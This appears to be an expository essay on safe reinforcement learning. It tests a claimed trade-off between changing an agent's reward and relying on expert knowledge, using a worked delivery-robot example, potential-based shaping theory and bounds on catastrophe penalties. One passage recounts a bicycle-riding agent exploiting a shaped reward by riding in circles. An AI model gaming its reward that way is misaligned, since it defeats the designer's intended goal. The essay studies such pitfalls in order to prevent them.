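# Changing the reward or relying on expert foreknowledge: a trade-off in safe reinforcement learning

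## The claimed trade-off and the ideas behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has scored well. The method has produced strong players of Atari games and Go, and engineers have tried it on robots, helicopters and self-driving cars.

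Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some mistakes are too serious to accept. Designers have broadly two ways to keep an agent from making them. They can change the reward, for instance by adding a penalty for accidents, or they can use what somebody already knows about the dangers. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) argued that changing the reward may change the whole task, and that the second approach may require more expert knowledge than anyone has.

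### How an agent learns from rewards

Textbooks model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

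Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building, and two routes lead from a junction to the mail room. The corridor takes four steps and is safe. The shortcut takes two steps, but it crosses a landing at the top of an open stairwell, and one time in twenty the robot falls over the edge as it leaves the landing. A fall ends the trip. A delivery earns a reward of 10, and everything else earns 0.

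The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can involve chance, in which case it gives a probability π(a | s) for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting makes an early reward worth more than a late one, and it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. The usual objective is the expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π.

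With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 from the junction, and the shortcut is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55. The optimal policy therefore takes the shortcut, even though the robot falls down the stairs on one trip in twenty on average, because the reward has no term for wrecking the robot.

Suppose the designer adds a penalty of c for a fall. The shortcut is then worth 8.55 − 0.045c, which is less than 7.29 when c is greater than 28. With a penalty of 27, the robot still takes the shortcut and falls as often as it did with no penalty.

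These sums use the probability of a fall, which the robot does not know when it starts. Q-learning is a method for finding a good policy without it. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it would get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is one half and every estimate starts at zero. The first successful trip by the shortcut raises the value of walking on from the landing to 5. The value of choosing the shortcut at the junction stays at zero, because the landing's estimated value was still zero when the robot made that choice. On the second trip, the junction value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The effect of the reward spreads backwards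 through the estimates one state at a time. A fall halves the landing's current value, and that reduction spreads backwards in the same way.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out about the alternatives, so it has to explore. The most common method, called ε-greedy, is to take a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. In large tasks, a table with a row for every possible camera image would be too big to store, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead. This is called a deep Q-network, or DQN. Neural networks are subject to catastrophic forgetting, which means they lose what they learned from experiences that no longer appear in their training data. Lipton and colleagues wrote their paper mainly about this problem.

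### Mistakes with no way back

Q-learning with a table provably reaches the optimal values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This is harmless in a video game, where the next game starts afresh, but the delivery robot would have to walk off the landing again and again.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. It cannot always recover from the visit. In their recurring example, a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash. Many theoretical results assume an ergodic environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, and such crashes violate that assumption. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without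 some knowledge from a source other than its own interaction with the system.

The problem is worse when falls are rare. The delivery robot has about a 36% chance of making its first twenty trips by the shortcut without falling. If that happens, its estimates won't reflect the danger of the stairs, and each trip will have strengthened its preference for the shortcut.

Engineers often let the agent crash in a simulator, and this helps. But García and Fernández point out that heavy optimisation in a simulator ends up exploiting the simplifications that every simulator makes, and what the agent learned there often does not carry over to the real machine.

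All this concerns safety while the agent learns, which is separate from whether its final policy is safe. In a common teaching example, an agent must get from one corner of a grid to another, past a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1, stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100, and the agent acts at random one time in ten. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, because that path is best for an agent that never moves at random. But this agent is still exploring, so its random moves sometimes send it over. Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates its estimates with the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, so it learns a longer path well away from the edge. If the designers gradually reduce the random moves to none, both algorithms end with the same path along the edge, but Q-learning falls many more times during learning.

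Definitions of safe reinforcement learning have changed on whether constraints must hold during both training and deployment. García and Fernández refer to respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify by respecting them in only one. A decade later, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) asks for constraints to hold in both.

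The stricter standard is hard to meet. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) say that existing approaches "inherently struggle" to keep a policy safe all the way from learning to operation. They propose learning a policy offline, without acting in the world, and then cautiously adjusting only a few of its parameters once it is running. In the experiments in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a primal-dual method, which adjusts the penalty for violations as training goes on, broke its safety limit significantly during training, whether the penalty started at 0 or at 4. Two rival methods stayed safe during training and recovered much faster from an unsafe start.

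### Two families of methods

Lipton and colleagues describe the field using García and Fernández's classification, which divides safe reinforcement learning methods into two classes. The first class changes the optimisation criterion, which is the quantity the agent tries to maximise, while the second keeps the criterion and changes how the agent explores.

The bluntest change of criterion is to judge each policy by its worst possible outcome. García and Fernández borrow an example from Matthias Heger, who proposed a version of Q-learning for this purpose in 1994. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ, so the first is better by one point under the ordinary criterion. In the worst case, the first returns only 44 + 2γ, while the second still returns 310 + 2γ. Most people would give up one point of expected return to avoid that risk, but an agent using the worst-case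 criterion would also give up a thousand points to avoid an event that may never happen. When Chris Gaskett tried Heger's algorithm in a cliff world with some randomness, he found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

Risk-sensitive criteria are milder. The agent maximises the expected return minus a weighted measure of risk, E(R) − βω, where the designer sets the weight β. How well this works depends on the choice of ω. Many researchers have used the variance of the return, but García and Fernández use a grid example from Geibel and Wysotzki to show that variance can fail to reflect the danger of errors. The grid contains error states that end the episode. Reaching a goal earns 1, everything else, including an error, earns 0, and each move has a 0.21 probability of going in the wrong direction. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as it can has no more variance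 than one that heads for the goals. Every policy also has the same worst outcome, so the worst-case criterion doesn't help either. Geibel and Wysotzki instead let ω be the probability of ending in an error state, which is surely closer to what a designer means by risk. However, the agent has to learn that probability by running into errors repeatedly.

Under a constrained criterion, the agent maximises expected return, but only among policies that respect certain limits. The New York State tax department used a system of this kind to plan its collections under legal, business and resource constraints. In their survey, García and Fernández treat constraints as a change to the optimisation criterion because they judge that adding limits transforms it enough. They admit that the original criterion in some sense remains, which would put constraints in the other class. Kushwaha and colleagues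 report that constraints have since become the prevalent formalism in the field.

The simplest way to use outside knowledge in exploration is to give the agent a good start. The winners of the helicopter-hovering task at a 2009 reinforcement learning competition ran an evolutionary search over neural networks and included copies of error-free teacher policies in the initial population. Another approach is to learn from demonstrations. Pieter Abbeel and co-workers recorded a teacher flying a helicopter, used the recordings to model its dynamics, and worked out a policy in the model before trying it on the real helicopter.

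A teacher can also help during learning. In some systems the agent asks for help when it is unsure. In an early version by Jeffery Clouse, the agent asked whenever all the available actions had similar Q-values, which works poorly in a maze, where most actions really do have similar values. In García and Fernández's method, the agent asks when the current state is too far from any state it already knows. In other systems the teacher decides when to step in. One group gave the teacher a joystick with a button that both punished the robot and handed over control, so that the teacher could steer the robot somewhere better. García and Fernández note that the teacher may be a person or a simple controller, and need not be an expert in the task.

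The remaining branch of the exploration class, risk-directed exploration, uses no teacher. The agent computes a risk measure from its own experience and uses this measure to help choose which actions to try. Gehring and Precup, for example, track how large the corrections to each Q-value tend to be. Large corrections mean that an action's outcomes are hard to predict, so the agent steers away from it.

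García and Fernández list these main drawbacks for each group:

| Group | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|
| Worst-case criterion | Too pessimistic; variance is a poor guide to risk in some domains; the true long-term value of actions gets lost; no warning of risk early in learning |
| Risk-sensitive criterion | Too pessimistic if the criterion is conservative; the true long-term value of actions gets lost; no warning of risk early in learning |
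| Constrained criterion | Often computationally intractable; the right limits are hard to choose; limits on the return or its variance do not suit every domain |
| Initial knowledge | The bias may lead to a suboptimal policy; later exploration can still reach catastrophic states; complex representations are hard to initialise |
| Demonstrations | The quality of the demonstrations limits the agent; it has no guidance in states that nobody demonstrated |
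| Teacher advice | Agents that ask for help detect short-term risk but not long-term risk; teachers who volunteer advice go by feeling, and may have to watch constantly |
| Risk-directed exploration | No warning of risk early in learning |

The complaint about early warnings reflects a difference in the sort of safety each class addresses. According to García and Fernández, most work on changed criteria aims to produce a safe final policy, with little attention to safety during learning. Outside knowledge is the main tool for making the early steps safe.

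The two classes overlap. García and Fernández note that changing the criterion also changes exploration, so strictly speaking their exploration class includes the other one. For example, the delivery robot mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value. A penalty for falls lowers the value of the shortcut, so after a few falls the robot takes it less often, even while it is still learning. Methods in the exploration class differ from the others in that they leave the criterion unchanged.

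### The trade-off in four premises

Lipton and colleagues state their trade-off near the end of a revised version of their paper, where they distinguish their work from earlier research. They write that safety research that perturbs the reward "requires little foreknowledge, but fundamentally changes the objective globally," while methods that rely on expert knowledge "may presume an unreasonable level of foreknowledge." By foreknowledge they mean what the designers must know about the dangers, or about safe behaviour, before the agent has met any danger. They offer their own method, intrinsic fear, as an improvement on both. In this method, the agent learns a penalty from past catastrophes.

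A change to the objective is "global" here if it alters which actions are best in states far from any danger. Suppose the delivery robot also has to choose between two safe lifts in the lobby, nowhere near the stairs. One always takes the same time, and the other is usually faster but occasionally slow. If the designer subtracts the variance of the return from the robot's objective to try to keep it off the landing, the robot may also start taking the steady lift and arrive later on most days, with no gain in safety.

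The two sentences pack in four separate claims:

1. Perturbing the reward needs little foreknowledge.
2. Perturbing the reward changes the objective globally.
3. Methods that rely on expert knowledge leave the objective alone.
4. Methods that rely on expert knowledge presume more foreknowledge than designers can reasonably have.

Lipton and colleagues imply, but never state, that expert methods leave the objective unchanged. If these methods also changed it, they would have both faults and there would be no trade-off. The claim matches García and Fernández's definition of the exploration class, but it fits less well with several methods they put in that class, where the teacher's advice takes the form of a reward.

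The published criticisms support the other claims to different degrees. García and Fernández say that a transformed criterion loses the true long-term value of actions, which is close to saying that it changes the objective globally. They mostly worry that expert knowledge will be insufficient when the agent explores beyond what it knew at the start or reaches a state nobody demonstrated. The objection that these methods require too much knowledge in advance comes from Lipton and colleagues, who say that such methods typically need an oracle or extensive prior knowledge of the environment. At the extreme, they describe a search confined to policies already known to be safe, which they think is infeasible in any reasonably complex environment.

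They also simplify the classification. Their summary lists two classes, methods that perturb the objective and methods that use external knowledge, and omits risk-directed exploration. That approach doesn't change the objective or require an expert, so in principle it avoids the trade-off, but the agent learns about risks only by taking them. They also switch from perturbing the "objective function" to perturbing the "reward function", although a worst-case criterion leaves every reward unchanged and changes only how the agent uses them. The trade-off makes most sense if "perturbing the reward" covers both changing the rewards and changing how the agent uses them.

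Each of the four claims needs its own test, because the dilemma weakens if any one of them fails. Whether a changed reward changes the best policy can be proved exactly. The claim about little foreknowledge can be checked partly by arithmetic. The designer of the delivery robot needed a penalty above 28, and could not have worked that out without knowing how often the robot falls. What experts have to know, and how hard it is to get that knowledge from them, depends on the method and the task, and the evidence for this comes from experiments.

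## When a changed reward changes the best policy

We can see how a change to the reward affects the optimal policies by comparing the best actions before and after it. Let A(s) be the set of actions with the highest value in state s under the original objective, and let A′(s) be the corresponding set under the changed objective. If A′(s) = A(s) in every state, the optimal policies are unchanged. If the sets differ only in danger states, which lie within a few steps of a catastrophe, we call the change local. If they also differ in states further from a catastrophe, we call it global.

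This definition treats all distant changes alike, even though some can make the agent safer. The delivery robot might start taking a slower lift in the lobby for no good reason, or entering the building another way to avoid the stairs. Both changes are global, but only the slower lift has no benefit. Lipton and colleagues' complaint is strongest when a perturbation alters choices that don't affect safety.

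### Criteria that apply in every state

The worst-case criterion changes the best policy most. In Heger's example, an agent using this criterion gives up one point of expected return to raise its worst possible return by 266 points. Even a slightly pessimistic agent would make this trade. If it maximised a weighted average of expected and worst-case return, it would switch if the worst case had a weight above 1/267. But the pure worst-case agent would switch even if the bad outcome had a probability of one in a billion, because it ignores probabilities.

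García and Fernández give the update rule for Heger's version of Q-learning:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

The estimate can fall but never rise. If the delivery robot has one slow ride in a lift, the estimate stays low no matter how many quick rides follow. The rule has no term for stairs or falls, so it affects estimates in the lobby as much as on the landing. Heger later proposed ignoring outcomes rarer than some chosen probability. Gaskett tried weighting the best and worst next actions equally, and the agent was still as pessimistic as Heger's, although it sometimes reached the goal. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive.

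Penalties on variance can also change which policy is best. Researchers have either subtracted the variance directly or maximised an exponential utility, β⁻¹ log E(exp βR). For small β, this utility is roughly E(R) + (β/2)Var(R), so a negative β penalises variance.

For the delivery robot, the shortcut returns 9 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 3.85. If the designer subtracts a third of the variance, the shortcut's score drops from 8.55 to 7.27, just below the corridor's 7.29, and the robot stays off the landing. But the same penalty also affects the choice between two lifts on a trip with no open stairwell. With the steady lift, the trip always takes four steps. With the other, it takes two steps with probability 0.8 and eight otherwise. This lift is faster on average and has the higher expected return, 8.16 against 7.29, but its variance is 2.85, and subtracting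 a third of that leaves 7.21. The robot therefore takes the steady lift, which lengthens its average trip from 3.2 steps to 4 without making anyone safer.

García and Fernández add that variance counts good surprises as heavily as bad ones, and that it can understate rare but very severe losses. More fundamentally, the variance of the return can't reflect a harm that the return leaves out. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, trained a controller for a tank that feeds a distillation column. The reward depended only on how close the outflow was to an ideal rate of 0.8, and the controller failed if the tank's level left its permitted range. A controller that always chooses 0.8 ignores the tank's level but gets the best possible return every time, so its return has no variance. Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm found this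 policy whether Geibel and Wysotzki set it to avoid risk or to seek it.

Their own criterion uses ρ, the probability of ending in an error state. The agent maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the expected return and the weight ξ starts at zero and rises until the risk reaches a limit. Their grid is six squares by six, with error states along two edges, one goal beside the error states and another in the far corner. The highest-return policy had a mean value of 0.46, and the lowest-risk policy had 0.442, only about 4% less. The lowest-risk policy headed for the more distant goal from one square near the error states.

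In their printed policy maps, the lowest-risk policy differs from the highest-return policy in seven squares, not counting those where symmetry makes two moves equally good. The compromise their algorithm chose, with a risk limit of 0.13, differs in four. All of these squares are within two moves of an error state. Changing the criterion therefore had a very local effect, although the grid is small.

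García and Fernández object that changed criteria lose the true long-term value of actions. This objection applies to Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm, which gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes whenever it corrects an estimate. Geibel and Wysotzki note that no explicit formula links that algorithm's risk setting to the resulting values. The objection mostly does not apply to Geibel and Wysotzki's own method, because the agent keeps separate tables for return and risk and combines them only to choose an action. The return table still holds true long-term returns, but for the cautious policy rather than the best policy under the original reward.

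### How a penalty spreads from one state

Even a penalty on a single event can change choices far away. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each action to the best value available in the next state:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, so a penalty that lowers the value of the landing spreads backwards to the start of the trip, as a reward does.

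Suppose the robot starts at the entrance, six steps before the junction, and could instead cross a courtyard and reach the mail room in nine steps without passing the stairs. With no penalty, the route through the junction is worth 0.9⁶ × 8.55 = 4.54 and the courtyard is worth 0.9⁸ × 10 = 4.30, so the robot goes through the junction and takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 15 for a fall, the shortcut is worth 7.88 at the junction, still more than the corridor's 7.29. But from the entrance, the route through the junction is now worth 4.19, less than the courtyard's 4.30, so the robot crosses the courtyard.

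The penalty has changed the best action eight steps from the fall but not two steps from it. At the entrance, any penalty above 10 changes the best action, because the courtyard is nearly as quick as the shortcut. At the junction, the penalty has to exceed 28, because the only alternative is much slower. This change is global by the definition above, but it is hard to object to, since the robot avoids the risk where doing so adds the least time.

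With a penalty of c for a catastrophe, the expected return of a policy π becomes V^π − cρ^π, where ρ^π is the discounted probability that the policy leads to the catastrophe. If two policies have the same ρ, the penalty doesn't change which has the higher expected return. A penalty for falls therefore can't affect the choice between two lifts on a trip that avoids the stairs, while a penalty on variance can. However, if every route crosses the landing and the penalty outweighs the value of the delivery, discounting makes a slow lift, which postpones the fall, attractive.

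Geibel and Wysotzki show that the two ways of changing an objective can be equivalent. If return V and risk ρ have the same discount factor, maximising ξV − ρ gives the same optimal policies as adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. Their algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, which would correspond to a penalty of about 1.6 in a grid where reaching a goal earns a reward of 1.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

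Designers also add rewards to speed up learning, and this can go wrong in a different way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

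In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a line of four states leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal gains 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1. Going forward and back then gains 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each move away from the goal fixes this, because going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

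### Changes that leave every best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the reverse holds too.

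To prove it, write out the added reward over three steps, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The added reward then changes the return from s₀ by −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so it can't change which policy is best.

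The proof also shows that potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies from a given start, which is more than the theorem needs. A nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal, which is useful because practical algorithms often miss the optimum. For this reason, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies and not just the best ones. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential-based shaping to a conservative field in physics, such as gravity, where walking up a hill and back to the start causes no net change in energy.

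Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, adding potential differences is the only change guaranteed not to make a worse policy look best in any environment. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, this proof relies on an assumption about the transition probabilities that Jenner and colleagues later weakened. The notes also credit Porteus with an earlier version of the invariance result, from 1975.

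If the designer knows the environment, many more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which ones. A new reward R₂ keeps the same optimal policies if there is some function Ψ for which

E[ R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was already optimal in s. Here S′ is the random next state, and Ψ acts as the value function for the new reward.

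A penalty of 5 for a fall meets this condition for the delivery robot. It isn't a difference of potentials, but it is too small to change the best action at the entrance or the junction, so the optimal policy stays the same. If polishing the landing raises the chance of a fall from 5% to 15%, however, the same penalty does change the optimal policy. The shortcut is then worth 7.65 without the penalty, which is still more than the corridor, but 6.98 with it, which is less. The designer therefore has to know the chance of a fall to tell whether a penalty of 5 changes the optimal policy.

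Some changes to the reward have no effect in one building and a perverse effect in another. Suppose the designer adds 1 to the reward for each safe crossing of the landing and subtracts 19 for each fall. With one fall in twenty crossings, the average change is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, so every value stays the same. In a building with one fall in a hundred crossings, the same change adds an average of 0.80 per crossing, which is a bonus for using the stairs. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a change that has no effect on expected rewards in one can produce any expected rewards in the other. A designer who tests a modified reward in a simulator might therefore see no change and still get a different best policy in the real building.

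### Why invariant shaping cannot keep an agent out of danger

Potential-based shaping never changes the optimal policy, so it can't make an optimal robot avoid the landing if the original optimal policy crosses it. Suppose the designer gives the landing a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the robot receives a shaping reward of −10 for stepping onto the landing and 0 − (−10) = 10 for stepping off it, so the two cancel.

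With γ = 0.9, entering subtracts 9 and leaving adds 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the junction, so the two cancel. The shortcut is still worth 8.55 and the corridor 7.29, and a potential of −1,000 would make no difference. A change that preserves every optimal policy also preserves any dangerous ones, so if the dangerous route is best under the original reward, a penalty can keep the agent off it only by changing the best policy.

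The robot even gets the refund when it falls, because of a condition on how episodes end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) credits this condition to Grześ (2017). If an episode ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) has no time to shrink. When this term depends on where or when the episode ends, it can favour some policies over others. The usual safeguard is to give every terminal state a potential of zero.

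Suppose the designer ignores this and gives the foot of the stairs a potential of −10 as well. A robot that falls then gets back little of the earlier penalty, and its return drops by 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, just as it would with an ordinary penalty of 9 for a fall. The shaping deters falls only because it breaks the condition that guarantees an unchanged best policy. With a potential below about −31 at the foot of the stairs, the robot would take the corridor.

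Potential-based shaping can still affect how the robot learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both agents make the same corrections to their estimates, because the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's correction and the starting estimates for s′ and s add the same amount to the second's.

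The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most common ways of choosing actions, including ε-greedy, depend only on the differences between actions, so agents that use them behave identically. This makes the two families of safety methods harder to separate. Potential-based shaping changes the reward, but for these learners it is equivalent to giving the agent initial knowledge, which García and Fernández classify as a way of changing exploration.

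For the delivery robot, a potential of −10 on the landing is therefore a pessimistic first guess. With all other estimates at zero and a correction size of one half, the first trip across the landing lowers the shortcut's estimate at the junction to −4.5. If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will use the corridor from then on. If it sometimes moves at random, it will cross the landing again, learn that the guess was too low, and eventually return to the shortcut. Such shaping can reduce accidents early in learning, but the protection wears off as the robot gains experience.

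A potential meant to deter the agent from dangerous states can also make learning very slow, because it lowers the agent's starting estimates. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose starting estimates are too low may need time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions just to find the goal. In an environment without randomness, starting with estimates that are too high keeps the time polynomial.

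Choosing a good potential also takes foreknowledge, although the invariance theorem requires none. Klassen points out that the ideal choice is Φ = V*, the optimal value function, which makes learning easy because all the optimal values become zero. But a designer who knew V* would have little left to learn. In their grid-world experiments, Ng and colleagues based their potential on the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time.

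Researchers have since found ways to preserve the optimal policies without potentials. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method that lets the added reward depend on the agent's actions. Bahrpeyma describes how the method uses the agent's value estimates to correct the added reward at each step, so that the originally optimal actions stay tied for best, with all others below them. The method helps with exploration bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with hard-to-find rewards. It would not help the delivery robot, because the correction would cancel any penalty that made the corridor look better than the shortcut.

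### Which objective counts as the original

So far the standard of comparison has been the designer's original reward. That is a poor standard for the delivery robot, because the reward has no term for a wrecked robot and no owner would want the policy it makes optimal. A penalty for falls could equally be considered a correction, since it brings the reward closer to what the owner wanted.

Under Bahrpeyma's framework, the task reward is the only standard for judging the result when a designer adds a term to that reward, but other standards, such as the intended task or human judgement, are allowed when a method replaces the reward altogether.

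The courtyard route is a side effect when judged by the written reward, but an improvement when judged by the owner's wishes, because the robot now accounts for a real drawback that it used to ignore. The steady lift is a mistake by either standard, since it slows deliveries on a trip with no stairs.

But a correction has to be accurate. Suppose a fall is as bad for the owner as losing two deliveries, a loss of 20. A penalty of 20 then reproduces the owner's objective. The robot takes the courtyard from the entrance, and if it ever reaches the junction, it takes the shortcut. A penalty of 100 would replace one wrong objective with another, and would send the robot down the corridor from the junction even though the shortcut is better under the owner's objective.

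The penalty also has to be attached to the right event. A penalty of 2 for stepping onto the landing keeps the robot off it as effectively as a penalty of 40 for a fall. But suppose the owner then installs a railing that prevents falls, so the shortcut is worth 9. A robot penalized only for falls will start using it. If the robot is still penalized 2 for every crossing, the shortcut is worth only 7, so it will keep taking the corridor even though the landing is now safe.

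Geibel and Wysotzki argue that some harms shouldn't be included in the return. In their example, the return is the yield of a chemical plant that might explode. They think it inappropriate for the return to include the harm from an explosion as well, for instance when human lives are at stake. They also make the practical objection that a designer who sets a large negative reward for entering an error state still doesn't know how likely the agent is to enter one. They would rather constrain the probability of disaster to an acceptable level and maximise the yield within that limit.

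Their algorithm nevertheless combines return and risk in a weighted sum, which is the same as a penalty when both use the same discount factor. The main difference is that the designer sets the acceptable risk, and the algorithm searches for the weight that keeps the agent within it.

Whether perturbing the reward changes the objective therefore depends on which objective is the original. If it is the written reward, any penalty that keeps the agent off a route the reward favoured changes the objective. If it is what the designer wanted, the objective changes only when the perturbation misrepresents the harm or responds to something other than harm, as a variance penalty does. Neither standard supports the stronger claim that every perturbation has global effects, because the changes in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid all stayed close to the error states.

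### The same optimum, but different learning

These results concern the best policy, which an agent may take a long time to find or never find. The agent's policy differs more from the best one when the added reward changes during training, for example because the designers revise it or the agent learns it from experience. Bahrpeyma's framework, published in August 2026, deals with this case.

A potential can change over time without changing the optimal policies. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the terms still cancel if the addition at step k is γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, when the agent is in s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential in force when it arrives at s′. For example, if γ = 1 and the landing's potential is −4 when the robot arrives, the robot loses 4 units of reward on entry and regains 4 on exit, even if the designer changes the potential in between.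 If the program instead used an old potential of −10 on entry and the new one on exit, the robot would lose 6 units with each crossing, and the optimal policies would no longer be guaranteed to stay the same.

This mistake is easy to make with deep Q-networks. They usually store past experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so an old experience may include a reward based on a potential that has since changed. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating such rewards. If the program updates the potential of the arrival state but not the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and the theorem doesn't apply. If it recalculates both under the current potential, each version of the task has the right optimal policies. But the network is then learning a series of different tasks, and its targets move every time the potential changes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning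 will stabilize, or that the agent will avoid accidents in the meantime.

Adding the same constant b to every value of a fixed potential changes the reward at each step by (γ − 1)b. In a continuing task, this shifts every return by the same amount, so in theory it has no effect on which policy is best. But Bahrpeyma reports that when Müller and Kudenko tried it with deep reinforcement learning in 2025, the shift measurably changed how well the shaping worked.

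## How large a penalty for catastrophe has to be

The delivery robot stays off the landing only if a fall costs more than 28, and that figure depends on how often it falls. If a crossing ends in a fall with probability p, the shortcut is worth 9(1 − p) − 0.9pc at the junction. This is less than the corridor's 7.29 when

c > 1.9/p − 10

With one fall in a hundred crossings, the threshold is 180, and with one in a thousand it is 1,890.

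The designer doesn't always need to know p. If the penalty equals the owner's loss, such as the 20 for two lost deliveries, the robot can learn the probabilities itself and weigh the risk as the owner would. The designer then needs to estimate how bad the catastrophe is, but not where it happens or how likely it is. This supports Lipton and colleagues' claim that perturbing the reward needs little foreknowledge.

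Designers often want to rule out a behaviour rather than just discourage it, so the penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain from that behaviour. The size needed depends on the other rewards in the task, how long the catastrophe takes to occur, and how likely it is.

### Dangers the agent can predict

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a penalty large enough to rule out every unsafe action in tasks without randomness. In their example, a car is approaching a pedestrian too fast to avoid a collision, even if it brakes at once. They call such a state irrecoverable, because every sequence of actions from it ends in a safety violation. They assume that the violation comes within H steps. For the car, H is at most the time it needs to stop. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state for good and receives a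 reward of −C at every step.

The derivation compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max per step for H steps before the penalties begin, so its value is at most

[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

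C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives these values:

| Steps to the violation (H) | Penalty per step (C) must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The last column shows the total discounted penalty at the moment of the violation if the agent incurs C at every step from then on. For comparison, the highest possible return in such a task is 100. The penalty grows so fast because it has to offset the factor γᴴ by which the agent discounts a distant catastrophe.

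The exponent in the published derivation should be H + 1 rather than H, because H counts steps from the irrecoverable state and the agent needs one more step to get there. This raises the required C from 0.106 to 0.117 for H = 10, and from 151 to 153 for H = 500. A designer who set C just above the published bound would therefore have no guarantee.

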